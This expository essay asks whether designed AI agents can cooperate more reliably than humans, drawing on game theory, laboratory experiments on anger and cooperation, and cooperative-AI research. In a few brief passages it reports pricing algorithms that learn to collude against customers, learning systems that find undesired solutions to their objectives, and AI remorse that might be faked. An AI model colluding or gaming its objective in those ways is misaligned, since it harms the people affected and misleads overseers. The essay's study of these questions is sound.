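# Whether designed AI agents can be more reliably cooperative than humans

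## The claim, and the games used to test it

Cooperation means taking an action that leaves the agent worse off but benefits the other parties by more than the agent loses. Defection means declining to do so, in order to gain or avoid a loss at the others' expense. Economists, biologists and psychologists have studied both in people and animals for decades. The political scientist Robert Axelrod extended this research to computer programs by inviting experts to submit them to a tournament, which he described in a 1984 book. The subject now has practical importance because software drives cars, sets prices and trades shares, often dealing with other software. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) cites the "flash crash" of 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell by about 9% in a very short time and high-frequency trading programs played a major role.

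Some people expect machines to cooperate better than humans do. They argue that humans betray one another largely out of anger, fear and pride, and that an artificial agent without these emotions could see the mutual benefit of cooperation and keep cooperating. Critics usually reply that a machine cooperates only as far as doing so serves its objective.

### Four premises

The optimistic view needs four things to be true:

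1. People defect largely because of emotion.
2. A designed agent can lack those emotions.
3. An agent that reasons about mutual benefit will cooperate.
4. The design will hold in use, with real partners and real stakes.

No published work seems to argue for all four together. Various people have expressed parts of the view, mostly in writing about subjects other than cooperation games.

The clearest case about emotion comes from military robotics. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Ronald Arkin argues that robots could behave more ethically in battle than soldiers do, partly because engineers can build them without emotions that cloud judgment or lead to anger and frustration. His evidence includes a 2006 report from the Surgeon General's Office on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% of them reported mistreating noncombatants, such as by hitting or kicking someone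 unnecessarily, and those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report it as those with low levels. But the rate was also nearly twice as high among troops who had seen heavy combat and among those who screened positive for a mental health problem, so the link with anger may partly be due to what these people had gone through. The survey also measures respect for the laws of war, which is quite different from cooperating with an opponent.

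Arkin's own material is evidence against a purely emotional explanation. He takes from Hugo Slim's book *Killing Civilians* a list of reasons why people kill civilians in war, which includes revenge but also profit, strategic usefulness and the pre-emptive killing of people who might later fight. A calm agent with a bad goal could kill for any of the last three reasons. Arkin answers that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence and will probably remain so, which is a prediction about what designers will choose to build. The first advantage he lists for robots, that they need not put their own survival first, also concerns goals rather than feelings.

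The philosopher Eric Dietrich comes closest to making the whole argument. In *Homo sapiens 2.0*, he holds that machines could be morally better than humans because they would lack the evolutionary past that left humans with a core of bad behaviour. He also concludes that humanity should then bring about its own extinction, but the claim about cooperation does not need that step. Dietrich blames evolved preferences for kin, for one's own group and for mating, and he rejects the folk view that selfishness and pride are at fault and that a good upbringing can cure them. He also denies that intelligence brings concern for others, since plenty of intelligent people are evil. Designers would therefore have to add sympathy, which he regards as a felt emotion. This requirement departs from the optimistic view on its most distinctive point.

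Simple designed agents can clearly lack anger and fear. The survey *Artificial Emotion* (2025) gives the Go-playing program AlphaGo as an example of a system with no emotional mechanism. Whether designers should want this is less clear. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) points out that designers can make an AI simulate anger at unfair play or leave the anger out, but that an AI that does not really feel anger may be less effective at making people expect retaliation. If anger in humans works partly as a deterrent, an agent without it loses some deterrence.

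Some researchers have instead given agents emotion-like rules. Science News' *Can AI ‘feel’ guilt?* describes simulated agents that Theodor Cimpeanu of the University of Stirling and colleagues programmed with a form of guilt, a drive to punish themselves after doing harm. Arkin also had to consider building in emotions such as guilt, according to the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies article *Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?*

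The premise is even harder to assess for language models, because they respond to others' emotions whether or not they feel any themselves. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that a partner's emotion changed models' predictions of what the partner would do next. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, registered the emotion, but their decisions depended less on it and more on the partner's strategy than non-reasoning models' decisions did.

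The third premise, about reasoning, has its own history. Peter Danielson (1992), in *Artificial Morality*, built "moral robots", programs that accept moral constraints, and reported that they did better than amoral competitors in a tournament of games like the prisoner's dilemma. In a later encyclopedia entry, also called *Artificial Morality*, he conceded that early authors in this area had expected ethics to solve problems that game theorists consider impossible, and that later authors had lowered their expectations. Conitzer, in *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, asks whether AI might cooperate better than humans, either "on its own" or with deliberate design decisions. He then explores code that other agents can read, agents that are copies of one another, and memory that a designer can shape. Other proposals go as far as agents that merge their goals into one,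 and none of these approaches depends on agents lacking anger.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) made cooperation an explicit aim of AI research. It organised the field around the capabilities that cooperation requires: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and building institutions. In effect, the paper attributes failures of cooperation to a lack of these capabilities and does not list bad temper as a cause.

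Arkin himself became cautious about whether robots would behave as designed once in use. In *Communications of the ACM*, Arkin (2015) limited the case for armed robots to "bounded morality", meaning that a system keeps to moral standards within the situations it was built for. His examples are narrow missions such as clearing rooms or guarding a perimeter, and he wanted the robots to work alongside soldiers, not replace them. In a milder example from ordinary traffic, Dafoe and colleagues note that self-driving cars which performed well among other autonomous vehicles struggled with the assertiveness of human drivers, even when this was as subtle as inching forward at an intersection.

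### The objection

The main objection is that a machine's cooperation is only as good as its objective, the goal that people have programmed, trained or instructed it to pursue. An agent told to maximise its own earnings will defect when defection pays, even if it feels no anger. Another worry is that learning algorithms have, according to Dafoe and colleagues, a well-documented tendency to find unexpected or undesired solutions to the problems people set them.

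Even if the objection is right, machines can cooperate, and an agent whose objective counts other people's gains as well as its own may cooperate a great deal. The two sides disagree about whether cooperation depends mainly on removing emotion or on the agent's objective, and they expect different experimental results. If emotion is the main obstacle, removing it should raise cooperation even when the objective stays the same. If cooperation depends on the objective, changing the objective should raise or lower cooperation even in agents without emotions.

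### The prisoner's dilemma and its relatives

Most of the evidence comes from simple games. A social dilemma is a situation in which each party does better by defecting, yet all do better if all cooperate. The two-player version is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player chooses without knowing the other's choice. With the standard payoffs (Anna's first, Ben's second) it looks like this:

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
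|---|---|---|
| **Anna cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Anna defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ben cooperates, Anna gets 3 points by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If he defects, she gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning an action that gives its player a higher payoff than any alternative, whatever the others do. Ben faces the same choice, so if both players follow this reasoning, they get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Cooperation here fits the definition given at the start, because Anna gives up 1 or 2 points, depending on what Ben does, and he gains 3 or 4. Researchers vary the numbers, and Conitzer and Oesterheld use 4 where this table has 5, but the dilemma comes from the order of the payoffs.

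Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could defect and collect 5. The idea of equilibrium sharpens the objection about objectives, because even nearly perfect objectives may not be enough to ensure cooperation.

Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two AI agents that jointly provide a service. Each picks a quality level from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as the lower of the two. Each agent's payoff is the overall quality plus a bonus of 4 for choosing the lower level or 2 for a tie, so the agents want almost exactly what the public wants. If both choose 7, each gets 9. But one of them can drop to 6 and get 10, the other then does best by going to 5, and the undercutting continues until both choose 0 and get 2 each. That is the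 only equilibrium, and Conitzer and Oesterheld add that typical learning algorithms that consider only their own agent's payoff would converge to it. The example shows that agents with good intentions can fail to cooperate even when neither is angry or afraid, but because it is constructed, it doesn't show how often this happens.

Groups face the same problem in the public goods game, where players contribute to a common pot, the experimenter multiplies it, and everyone receives an equal share whether or not they contributed. Suppose four players have 10 coins each and the pot doubles. If all four contribute everything, the pot of 40 becomes 80 and each player leaves with 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 10. If one player holds back while the other three contribute everything, the pot of 30 becomes 60, everyone receives 15, and the player who held back leaves with 25. Each coin a player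 contributes returns only half a coin to that player, so contributing nothing is the dominant strategy. Shirado (2025) describes the real-world counterpart, a resource that everyone uses and nobody maintains. Individuals gain most by free-riding, but if everyone does, the resource runs out.

All of this holds for one-shot games. In a repeated game, players can respond to earlier moves, which changes what each choice earns. Suppose that after each round of the prisoner's dilemma there is a probability *p* of another round, and that both players use a strategy called grim trigger, in which they cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever. Cooperating throughout earns 3/(1 − *p*) on average. Defecting at once earns 5 now and 1 in every later round, for an average total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperation is at least as good when *p* is 1/2 or more, so two selfish players can sustain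 it if they think another round is likely enough. They can also sustain endless defection, since defecting forever is the best reply to someone who does the same.

### What counts as reliable cooperation

Obedience and coordination both look like cooperation in an experiment and need to be separated from it. Dafoe and colleagues describe AI alignment, the effort to make a machine want what its user intends, as a "vertical" problem with a clear principal. They place cooperation among "horizontal" problems, in which several principals have preferences that count. An obedient agent will cheat if its principal wants it to. Coordination involves parties with the same goal, such as drivers who must all pick one side of the road. They may fail through confusion, but none has a reason to betray the others.

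The last is unconditional generosity, which means cooperating whatever the partner does. Conditional cooperation means cooperating only with those who cooperate. The best-known conditional strategy is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Danielson's encyclopedia entry reports that work with programmed agents has tended to raise the importance of reciprocity and fairness at the expense of altruism, and that altruism alone will not solve common social dilemmas. For example, under the standard payoffs, an unconditional cooperator that plays ten rounds against a partner that always defects earns 0 and the partner earns 50. Tit for tat loses only the first round and earns 9 to the partner's 14.

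"More reliably cooperative" is also ambiguous, and evidence for one of its meanings is often not evidence for another. It can mean a higher rate of cooperation, which is what most experiments measure. It can also mean less variation across situations. An agent that cooperates in nearly every low-stakes round but almost never when the stakes are high may have a respectable average and still be useless when cooperation matters. A third meaning is resistance to exploitation. An agent that always cooperates does badly on this measure, despite a perfect record on the first two. Finally, the phrase can mean benefit to everyone affected, including people who are not playing. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the standard counterexample of pricing algorithms that learn to collude. The algorithms cooperate with each other, but customers pay higher prices.

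### Three kinds of designed agent

Fixed programs are the oldest kind of designed agent. In every game, they follow a rule their designer wrote, such as tit for tat. They have no moods that could change how they play, so the only doubt is whether the rule suits the partners they meet.

Agents trained by reward try out actions, receive a numerical reward after each one, and shift towards the actions that earned higher rewards. The researcher chooses the objective and the agents learn their behaviour from it, so these agents are the cleanest test of whether the objective produces cooperation. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives such agents different moral reward functions, some based on consequences and others on norms or virtues, and pairs them in repeated social dilemmas.

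Language models learn to predict text, most of it written by people. Their developers then train them further to follow instructions and, in reasoning models, to work through a problem before answering. A model's effective objective in a particular game therefore depends on the human writing, the later training and the prompt's instructions. It is risky to treat a language model as the emotionless calculator of the optimistic view, because the writing it learned from contains a great deal of human anger, fear and pride.

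## Experiments on people: whether emotion causes defection

The first premise of the optimistic view is that people defect largely because of emotion. If so, people should seldom defect when calm and often defect when provoked. Researchers have tested this by measuring how much people cooperate before and after making some of them angry.

### Cooperation without provocation

Calm people often defect. In *Back to the basics*, Motro, Kugler and Connolly (2016) ran a one-shot public goods game for pairs. Each player had $10, and the experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.5. Students who were in a neutral mood, and knew their partners were too, contributed $4.15 on average. Online participants playing for a dollar contributed 57 cents. In *The Effects of Induced Emotions on Pro-Social Behaviour*, Drouvelis and Grosskopf (2015) tested groups of three at the University of Birmingham. People who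 had just watched a cheerful film clip contributed about 6 of their 20 tokens, close to the average in a similar British experiment that showed no film.

Repetition makes cooperation more profitable but doesn't guarantee it. Dreber, Rand and colleagues (2008), in *Winners don't punish*, had 104 people from colleges around Boston play prisoner's dilemmas in which there was always a 75% chance of another round. In one version, cooperating cost a player 1 unit and gave the partner 2, while defecting gained the player 1 unit and cost the partner 1. People cooperated in 21.2% of their decisions. When cooperating gave the partner 3 units instead, people cooperated in 43.0%.

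Two selfish players could have sustained full cooperation in both versions. With the lower benefit, cooperating throughout earns each of them 1 unit a round, or 4 in total on average. A player who defects against grim trigger earns 2 in the first round and nothing after that. So these people cooperated much less than self-interest alone could have supported, and nobody had tried to make them angry.

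In public goods games that run for many rounds with no way to punish free-riders, contributions typically start at a middling level and then fall. The usual explanation is conditional cooperation. Many people give roughly what they expect others to give, so they cut back when they see that they gave more than the rest, and others then cut back in response. The decline can happen without anger, though people who feel cheated may well be angry.

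All these rates vary with the payoffs, the stakes and the people taking part, so there is no single human cooperation rate to compare a machine with. A fair comparison requires people and machines to play the same game.

### What anger and sympathy do

Motro and colleagues made half of their players angry. The students wrote at length about a time when they had been angry, or else described a classroom. The online participants read about an unrepentant drunk driver who received a short sentence, or about marine biologists. The experimenters then told each player whether the partner was feeling angry or neutral. They ran the contribution game with 185 students and 260 online participants, and these were the average contributions:

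| Player's mood | Partner's mood | Students, out of $10 | Online, out of 100 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 4.15 | 56.8 |
| Neutral | Angry | 4.80 | 63.0 |
| Angry | Neutral | 3.96 | 59.4 |
| Angry | Angry | 2.47 | 41.7 |

Angry people with neutral partners gave about as much as anyone else. Contributions fell only when both players were angry. In both samples, these pairs gave a little over 0.4 of a standard deviation less than neutral pairs, a moderate effect. The interaction between the two players' moods was statistically significant in the larger online sample but not in the student sample. The pattern therefore has some support, but the evidence is limited to two experiments by one team.

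This anger had nothing to do with the partner, but in everyday life people are usually angry *at* someone. *The effect of partner-directed emotion in social exchange decision-making* (2013) describes an attempt to provoke anger at a partner. Participants exchanged essays with three partners, who were in fact fictional. One partner's essay described coping with cancer, to arouse sympathy. Another partner rated the participant's own essay harshly and added, "This is the stupidest thing I have ever read." The third was neutral. Participants then played three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and three of a trust game with each partner. In the trust game, one player can send money, which is quadrupled, and the other can return half or keep everything.

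In the prisoner's dilemma, people defected more against the insulting partner than against the neutral one, while sympathy made no significant difference. In the trust game, sympathy reduced defection compared with the neutral partner, and anger had no significant effect. The rise in defection after the insult came almost entirely from participants who had done worse on a test of cognitive control, which required them to press a key for one letter and hold back for others. This result about cognitive control is fragile because the analysis covered only 29 people, or about 15 in each group once they were split by test performance.

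The insult makes the participant angry, but it also gives the participant information about the partner. Even a calm player might defect after reading it, because someone who writes such a comment seems unlikely to cooperate. Motro and colleagues avoid this problem by making players angry about something unrelated, and they found that a player's own anger was not enough to lower contributions.

Drouvelis and Grosskopf also used an unrelated source of emotion, a scene from the film *My Bodyguard* in which a bully harasses a boy at his new school. Their 330 participants saw either this or a clip of Mr Bean dancing in the street. Angry people contributed 4.91 tokens on average and happy people 6.19. When players knew in advance that they could punish one another, the averages were 7.41 and 9.81. Neither difference was significant at the usual 5% level on a simple test, but the effect of mood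 was significant in an analysis that pooled all participants and accounted for gender.

The experiment had no neutral group, so it cannot show whether anger lowered contributions or happiness raised them. Drouvelis and Grosskopf compare their happy groups with an earlier British experiment that induced no emotion, and find no significant difference. But with punishment, the average contribution in that earlier experiment was 7.21 tokens, slightly below the angry groups' average. Without punishment it was 5.88 tokens, which is above the angry groups' average, so only this second comparison suggests that anger lowered contributions.

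A good mood does not reliably prevent defection either. In an experiment with 490 participants, reported in *Happiness and Cooperation*, Proto, Sgroi and Nazneen (2017) found that people put into a positive mood cooperated less in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Proto and colleagues note that a positive mood can make people more helpful, but can also turn their attention inward and lead them to use less information.

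### Anger in repeated games

*The Influence of Anger on Strategic Cooperative Interactions* (Castagnetti, Massaro and Proto, 2021) provides the best evidence for the first premise. The researchers showed 62 people in a British laboratory either the bullying scene from *My Bodyguard* or footage of Alaskan scenery, then had them play several repeated prisoner's dilemmas with changing partners. Each round had a 75% chance of being followed by another, and the payoffs made cooperation more profitable for both players.

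Over the whole experiment, cooperation was almost 18% lower in the angry group. In the first repeated game, the gap was about 10% and not significant. The calm players moved towards steady cooperation as they gained experience, but the angry players did not. Castagnetti and colleagues estimated that angry players more often defected whatever their partner did and less often used conditional strategies such as tit for tat. But once two players had both cooperated in a round, they cooperated again about 98% of the time in either group. Anger seems to have made cooperation harder to establish but had little effect on it once established.

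Angry players earned £10.80 on average and calm players £16.62. This gap overstates the cost of defection, because the sessions had a time limit and angry players decided more slowly, so they played fewer games. Their slowness also counts against the idea that they simply lashed out. In the 20 participants with usable heart data, Castagnetti and colleagues found that anger reduced the fast beat-to-beat variation in heart rate that reflects activity in the calming branch of the nervous system. They suggest that people were suppressing their anger and that the effort left them less able to think strategically. With so few participants, this is only a plausible guess.

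A second experiment, online with 73 people, replaced the human partners with computer programs. Angry and calm participants behaved alike towards programs that always cooperated and programs that always defected. Against tit for tat and grim trigger, calm participants cooperated 60% of the time and angry ones 55%, although cooperating more would have earned them more. So anger made people slightly worse at seeing that a partner would reward cooperation, but no more willing to exploit a helpless one. *Anger and Strategic Behavior* (2020) reports a similar result. In that preregistered experiment, anger impaired people's strategic thinking in a "beauty contest", a game in which players choose numbers and have to anticipate the others' choices.

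The effect was much smaller online (5%) than in the laboratory (18%), possibly because each laboratory session was either all angry or all calm. Angry people there met only angry partners, and each defection gave the next player a reason to defect. The two samples and settings also differed in other ways. If feedback between partners explains part of the gap, that fits the results of Motro and colleagues, in which one calm player was enough to prevent the fall in contributions. The 62 laboratory participants would then also be weaker evidence than 62 independent participants, because people in the same session would have influenced one another.

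### Quick decisions, slow decisions and the "heart"

A separate line of research asked whether people are more generous when they decide intuitively. In 2012, Rand, Greene and Nowak reported that people who decided quickly contributed more in public goods games. The explanation that Rand and others developed is that cooperation usually pays in daily life, where people meet again and can punish each other, and so it becomes a habit. Given time to think, people notice that a one-shot laboratory game is different, and choose the selfish option. On this account, reflection is the cause of defection, roughly the reverse of what the optimistic view expects. (Some language models also cooperate less when they reason before answering.)

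The finding did not hold up well. Bouwmeester and others (2017) repeated the time-pressure experiment in many laboratories, following a plan registered in advance, and found no effect. Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues (2020), in *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited*, combined 82 experiments, with 29,315 participants in total, all using one-shot games with real money. Some experiments made people decide within ten seconds, some distracted them with a second task or tired them out beforehand, and others asked them to rely on intuition or feeling.

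Overall, these treatments raised cooperation by 2.19 percentage points, but the individual results ranged from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 32. Most of the large effects came from six experiments that told people to rely on emotion over reason, in which cooperation was about 15 points higher than when people relied on reason. In the other 76 experiments, the average effect was 1 point and not statistically significant. Kvarven and colleagues calculate that a single experiment would need about 50,000 participants to have a good chance of detecting an effect that small.

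Rand has objected that many participants do not follow the instructions, for example by taking longer than ten seconds to decide, and that this hides a real effect. When Kvarven and colleagues counted only people who complied, they found a positive effect, even without the six emotion experiments. They argue that this comparison is misleading because people who decide within ten seconds may differ from those who don't, and dropping the rest undoes the random assignment. They also found that experiments with better compliance did not clearly tend to show larger effects. Their position seems stronger, though it leaves room for a small effect.

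In the six emotion experiments, people told to follow their feelings cooperated more, which appears to contradict the first premise. But an instruction to use your heart sounds like a request to be nice, and an instruction to use your brain sounds like a warning not to be exploited. Kvarven and colleagues think that participants may have done what they thought the experimenter wanted. Even if the effect is real, people told to rely on emotion in a calm laboratory probably draw on sympathy or warmth, so the result is weak evidence of what they would do when furious.

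The other 76 experiments give no sign that making people deliberate leads them to cooperate more, as it should if feeling were the obstacle and clear thinking the remedy. The average effect, if there is one, goes slightly the other way. However, these were one-shot games, in which a selfish player who thinks carefully has reason to defect. In the repeated games of Castagnetti and colleagues, where such a player has reason to cooperate, anger got in the way.

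### Emotions that sustain cooperation

The economist Robert Frank argued in 1988 that some emotions are useful because they stop people from acting on narrow self-interest. Drouvelis and Grosskopf summarise his view as the claim that natural selection has favoured people whose emotions influence their decisions. For example, in the standard prisoner's dilemma, Anna gets 5 for defecting on a cooperator and 3 for cooperating with one. Suppose she would feel guilty about betraying a cooperator, and the guilt is as bad for her as losing *g* points. Betrayal is then worth 5 − *g* to her, so if *g* is more than 2, she does better by cooperating with anyone who cooperates. Against a defector she still prefers to defect, because she gets 1 instead of 0 and has nothing to feel guilty about.

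So guilt makes Anna a conditional cooperator even in a one-shot game. If Ben is the same and each can tell what the other is like, mutual cooperation becomes a Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection remains one too, so Frank's account depends on people recognising the emotion in others through signs that are hard to fake, such as blushing. Guilt commits Anna to a choice that she would otherwise have a reason to abandon. In the calculation, guilt only changes what Anna gains from each outcome, so a designer could give a program the same preference by subtracting *g* points from its reward.

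Anger can also act as a commitment. In a one-shot game, a selfish player will never pay to punish someone who has already defected, because punishment won't recover the money and the two will not meet again. Other players can work this out, so a selfish player's threat to punish is worthless. A person who gets angry may punish anyway. The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter brought this into the laboratory by adding a second stage to the public goods game, in which players see what the others gave and can pay to reduce the others' income. In the version Drouvelis and Grosskopf used, each point of punishment cost the punisher 1 unit and the target 3. As in earlier experiments of this kind, people punished those who had given less than they had themselves. Announcing the punishment stage raised contributions by 2.5 tokens among angry people and 3.6 among happy ones. Both increases were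 larger than the difference in contributions between angry and happy people playing under the same rules.

However, angry people in the announced version also punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had. They did so in 12.5% of such cases, compared with 3.4% for happy people, although the difference was not quite significant. Average earnings were lower in the angry groups (18.67 units) than in the happy ones (22.24), mainly because of the cost of punishment.

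Dreber and colleagues tested whether punishment benefits players in repeated games, where people can also respond to defection by defecting. They let some players pay 1 unit to make their partner lose 4. With this option, cooperation rose from 21.2% to 52.4% in the version with the lower benefit from cooperation, and from 43.0% to 59.7% in the higher-benefit version. But average earnings did not change significantly, because the cost of punishment cancelled out the gains. The people who punished most tended to earn least, and in the lower-benefit version none of the top five earners had punished anyone. Successful players answered defection with defection, much as tit for tat does, and did not escalate. Some pairs punished each other until the game ended, and both players lost heavily.

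Anger may still be useful. The top earners played among people who might punish them, and they may have profited from cooperation that other players had encouraged by punishing at their own expense. Dreber and colleagues also accept that punishment might raise earnings in longer games, once the threat is enough and people seldom have to carry it out. But the experiment shows that a player with a calm conditional strategy can do well without ever taking costly revenge. This supports the optimistic view, because such a strategy is easy to build into a machine.

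Guilt may help punishment work. A person who feels only anger when punished tends to retaliate, which can start several rounds of mutual harm. Someone who also feels guilt or shame is more likely to accept the punishment and cooperate next time.

In simulations reported by Science News, Theodor Cimpeanu and colleagues tested whether a form of guilt could survive among agents that copy success. In each simulation, 900 simple agents played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with their neighbours, using one of six strategies. After each turn an agent could copy a neighbour, and was more likely to copy one that had scored well. Under the most successful strategy, an agent that defected gave up points until it cooperated again, but only if it had information that its partner also lost points for defecting. In many of the simulations this strategy took over and most interactions became cooperative, particularly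 when guilt took away few points and agents interacted only with their neighbours.

The condition about the partner is essential. In a related model, *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (2023) reports that when any agent can meet any other, only this "social" form of guilt, which depends on what the partner feels, can evolve. Earlier work had found that agents which relieve their own guilt whatever their partners feel lose out to agents without guilt, a weakness they share with unconditionally generous agents.

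These agents do not feel anything, and "guilt" is a name for a rule about points. Such a rule can spread in the models under certain assumptions, but this does not show that human guilt arose the same way. The philosopher Sarita Rosenstock, who was not involved in the research, told Science News that it is also unclear what would count as a real sacrifice for an AI, since a chatbot can apologise without losing anything. Without some way to see inside the system, its remorse might be fake.

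### Greed, fear and mistakes

Defection can have causes other than emotion. With the standard payoffs, a player can defect to get 5 instead of 3 from a cooperator, which researchers call greed, or to get 1 instead of 0 from a defector, which they call fear. Despite their names, both motives can be plain calculations. Changing one number in the payoff table removes one motive and leaves the other. If a player got 2 instead of 0 for cooperating with a defector, the fear motive would disappear, but the player could still gain by exploiting a cooperator. Lowering the payoff for defecting on a cooperator from 5 to 2 would remove the greed motive, but a cooperator could still end up with 0.

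In that last game, suppose a player thinks the partner will cooperate with probability *q*. Cooperating earns 3*q* on average and defecting earns 1 + *q*, so cooperating is better only if *q* is more than 1/2. A program that put the chance at 40% would expect 1.2 points from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting, so it would defect. This would count as defecting out of "fear" even though the program has no emotions. Removing emotion therefore would not prevent this kind of defection, but better information about the partner might.

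In their experiments on anger, Motro and colleagues also asked separate groups to predict what a partner would contribute. Neutral students expected $5.54 from a neutral partner but only $2.60 from an angry one, and angry students also expected less from angry partners. Low expectations were apparently not enough to cause defection, because neutral players in the actual game gave slightly more to angry partners than to neutral ones. Motro and colleagues suggest that anger makes people pay closer attention to the other person's state, so that they act on an expectation that calm people hold but ignore. This remains a hypothesis, because the predictions and the contributions came from different people. If it is right, emotion and calculated caution work together in the angry pairs, and it makes little sense to attribute the defection to only one of them.

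People also defect by mistake. The calm participants who played online against tit for tat and grim trigger cooperated only 60% of the time, although they would have earned more by cooperating. A machine could easily do better by working out the game correctly, and a machine prone to anger would presumably do just as well if it made the same calculations.

In Motro and colleagues' study, when two angry students were paired, each kept back an average of $7.53 of their $10, compared with $5.85 when both were neutral. Students therefore withheld about three-quarters as much without induced anger as with it, and the online figures give almost the same fraction. Changing the payoffs can also matter more than changing the mood. When Dreber and colleagues raised the benefit of cooperation from 2 units to 3, the cooperation rate roughly doubled, though these were single sessions with different people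 in each.

These experiments don't settle how much defection outside the laboratory comes from emotion. Even "neutral" participants have feelings, perhaps including some distrust of strangers, and the experiments can only add emotion, not remove it as optimists propose to do with machines. A film clip about a bully also provokes much weaker anger than a divorce or a civil war, where people may ruin themselves to hurt an enemy. The premise is that fear and pride cause defection too, but none of these experiments induced either.

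Anger probably makes some people defect when they would otherwise have cooperated, especially when their partners are angry too. There is much less evidence for the stronger claim that people defect *largely* because of emotion. Calm people often defect, and they respond strongly to payoffs and the threat of punishment. Removing emotion would also remove guilt and sympathy, which give people reasons to cooperate beyond self-interest. A designer who left out guilt and sympathy along with anger would have to replace them with something else.

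## Theory: whether reasoning about mutual benefit leads to cooperation

Standard game theory predicts that calm players with no anger or guilt will defect, even though they would get 3 points each if both cooperated and only 1 each if both defected. This conflicts with the optimists' view that reason can replace those emotions, since players who see that mutual cooperation is better for both of them should choose it.

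Each player controls only their own move, so neither can choose between 3 points each and 1 point each. Defecting earns Anna more whatever Ben does, even if she trusts him. If she thinks he is 90% likely to cooperate, she expects 2.7 points from cooperating and 4.6 from defecting. If she thinks he is 10% likely to cooperate, she expects 0.3 and 1.4. So she gains more by defecting when she trusts him (1.9 points) than when she doesn't (1.1 points).

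If Anna were better at reasoning, she would only reach this conclusion faster. Reasoning can lead her to cooperate only if the situation changes so that her move influences Ben's, or at least gives her evidence about it.

### Repetition, with and without a known end

Suppose Anna and Ben will play exactly ten rounds and both know it. In the tenth round, cooperating can't earn them cooperation later, so each defects. Nothing they do in the ninth round can change that, so they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth round either. The same reasoning applies to the eighth round, and so on back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction. Players who follow it earn 10 points each, when cooperating throughout would have earned them 30 each.

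The argument assumes that both players are selfish, and also that Anna is sure that Ben will reason this way, that he is sure she will, and so on. Suppose instead that she thinks Ben is either playing tit for tat or always defecting. She could play tit for tat for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. This earns her 18 points more than always defecting if Ben is playing tit for tat and 1 point less if he isn't, so it is worth doing if she thinks the chance that he is playing tit for tat is above 1 in 19.

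In 1982, David Kreps and three other economists showed that two selfish players can cooperate through most of a long game if each suspects that the other might not be a perfectly rational egoist. This is a problem for the optimistic view because the cooperation depends on that doubt. Two selfish machines that could prove their rationality to each other would lose that cooperation.

If nobody knows which round will be the last, backward induction cannot start, and grim trigger can sustain cooperation. If Anna defects against it, she gains 2 points once and then loses 2 points in every later round. Cooperating is therefore at least as good for her if she can expect at least one more round on average, which requires the chance *p* of another round to be at least 1/2.

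The threshold depends on the temptation to defect. If exploiting a cooperator earned 9 points instead of 5, *p* would have to be at least 3/4. The threshold also depends on how Ben retaliates. Under tit for tat, he cooperates again once Anna does, so she could alternate between defecting and cooperating and earn 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. *p* must be at least 2/3 to make that unprofitable. Grim trigger deters defection in shorter relationships, but a single mistake ends cooperation permanently.

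Constant defection by both players remains an equilibrium however high *p* is, so Anna's choice depends on what she expects Ben to do. Suppose she is choosing between grim trigger and constant defection, and thinks Ben has chosen one of the two. When *p* is 3/4, grim trigger is better for her if she thinks the chance that Ben chose it is above 1/5. When *p* is exactly 1/2, grim trigger is no worse than constant defection only if she is certain that Ben chose it.

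Game theorists have proved that repeated games have a vast range of equilibria, some good and some terrible, and a player can't tell by reasoning alone which one the others will expect. Conitzer and Oesterheld also point out that cooperation in repeated games can be fragile. In a model by Moon and Conitzer, players on a social network hear about defections elsewhere and respond to them. As conditions changed gradually, the group able to sustain cooperation shrank suddenly from everyone to no one. Repetition also can't help with events that happen only once, such as a nuclear war.

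### Becoming the kind of agent that cooperates

In his 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*, the philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that reason supports cooperation even in a one-shot game. He argued that a rational person should choose a disposition and not just a series of moves. A "straightforward maximiser" always takes the most profitable action, while a "constrained maximiser" cooperates with people it recognises as like-minded and defects against everyone else. If people can tell each other's dispositions at least some of the time, constrained maximisers get opportunities to cooperate that straightforward maximisers miss. Gauthier's argument resembles Robert Frank's account of guilt, but it relies on a reasoned commitment instead of an emotion.

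Whether the constraint pays depends on how well people recognise each other. Suppose that half the population is constrained and that people meet at random. Two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate with probability *r*, and otherwise both defect. A straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one with probability *f*. With the standard payoffs, these are the average earnings:

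- A constrained maximiser earns 1 + *r* − *f*/2.
- A straightforward maximiser earns 1 + 2*f*.

Constrained maximisers earn more than defectors if *r*, the rate at which they recognise each other, is more than 2.5 times *f*, the rate at which defectors fool them. For example, if *r* is 80% and *f* is 20%, constrained maximisers earn 1.7 points and defectors earn 1.4. If *r* is 60% and *f* is 30%, constrained maximisers earn 1.45 and defectors earn 1.6.

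The required ratio of *r* to *f* also falls as the disposition becomes more common. It must be above 6.5 when only a tenth of the population is constrained, but just over 2 is enough when nearly everyone is. This makes the disposition much harder to introduce than to maintain.

Peter Danielson turned Gauthier's idea into programs that could examine one another. His conditional cooperator cooperates with any program that will cooperate with it. Danielson preferred the reciprocal cooperator, which cooperates only when it must to get the other program to cooperate. It defects against unconditional cooperators, collecting 5 points from each. This is an improvement by Gauthier's standard of self-interest, but it makes the agent less cooperative. Once the disposition is written as code, there is also a risk that two programs will each wait to find out what the other will do and never decide.

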